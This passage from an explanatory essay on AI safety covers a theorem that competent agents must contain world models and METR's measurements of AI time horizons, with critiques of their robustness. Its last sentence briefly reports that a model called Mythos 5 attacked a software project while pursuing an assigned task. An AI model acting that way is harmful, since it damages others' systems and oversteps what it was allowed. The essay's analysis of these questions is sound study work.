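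The theorem requires the agent to be competent, but not to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which Richens and colleagues note that current agents don't satisfy. The estimates can also be inconsistent, as in the running example. If an action leads to one of two states, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, an agent with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 could yield estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, since each is off by only 0.05. The theorem also avoids Shah's objection. A representation theorem can assign beliefs and utilities to an agent that acts at random, but this theorem concerns the real environment, and a random agent would not meet the bound.

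The theorem gives a reason to expect capable agents to have detailed knowledge of the world. It doesn't show that they will have goals of their own, because in this setting someone else supplies each goal. It also doesn't show that an agent uses the model to plan, only that its policy contains the information. And it covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, which excludes most of the real world. An agent that can steer towards any goal someone gives it could still do great harm if the goal were bad or poorly specified.

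### Long tasks without full coherence

Measurements of current models also suggest that competence over long periods doesn't require full coherence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Math for AI safety*, the horizon on a set of software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about 16 hours by May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

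The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 16-hour horizon anywhere between about 7 and 37 hours.

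Equal ratios of human completion time don't always represent equal progress in AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than those that take 30. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

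Even the lowest of these figures is close to a full working day for a skilled person. The models in the previous two sections, some of them recent, gave probabilities that didn't fit together and made choices that no single ranking explains. They can evidently still finish long tasks, at least about half the time. A horizon is measured on tasks that people set, so it doesn't show that a model has any lasting aim of its own. It supports the claim that AI will be capable more than the claim that it will seek power. But an AI can also act dangerously while pursuing a task someone gave it, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked the software project.
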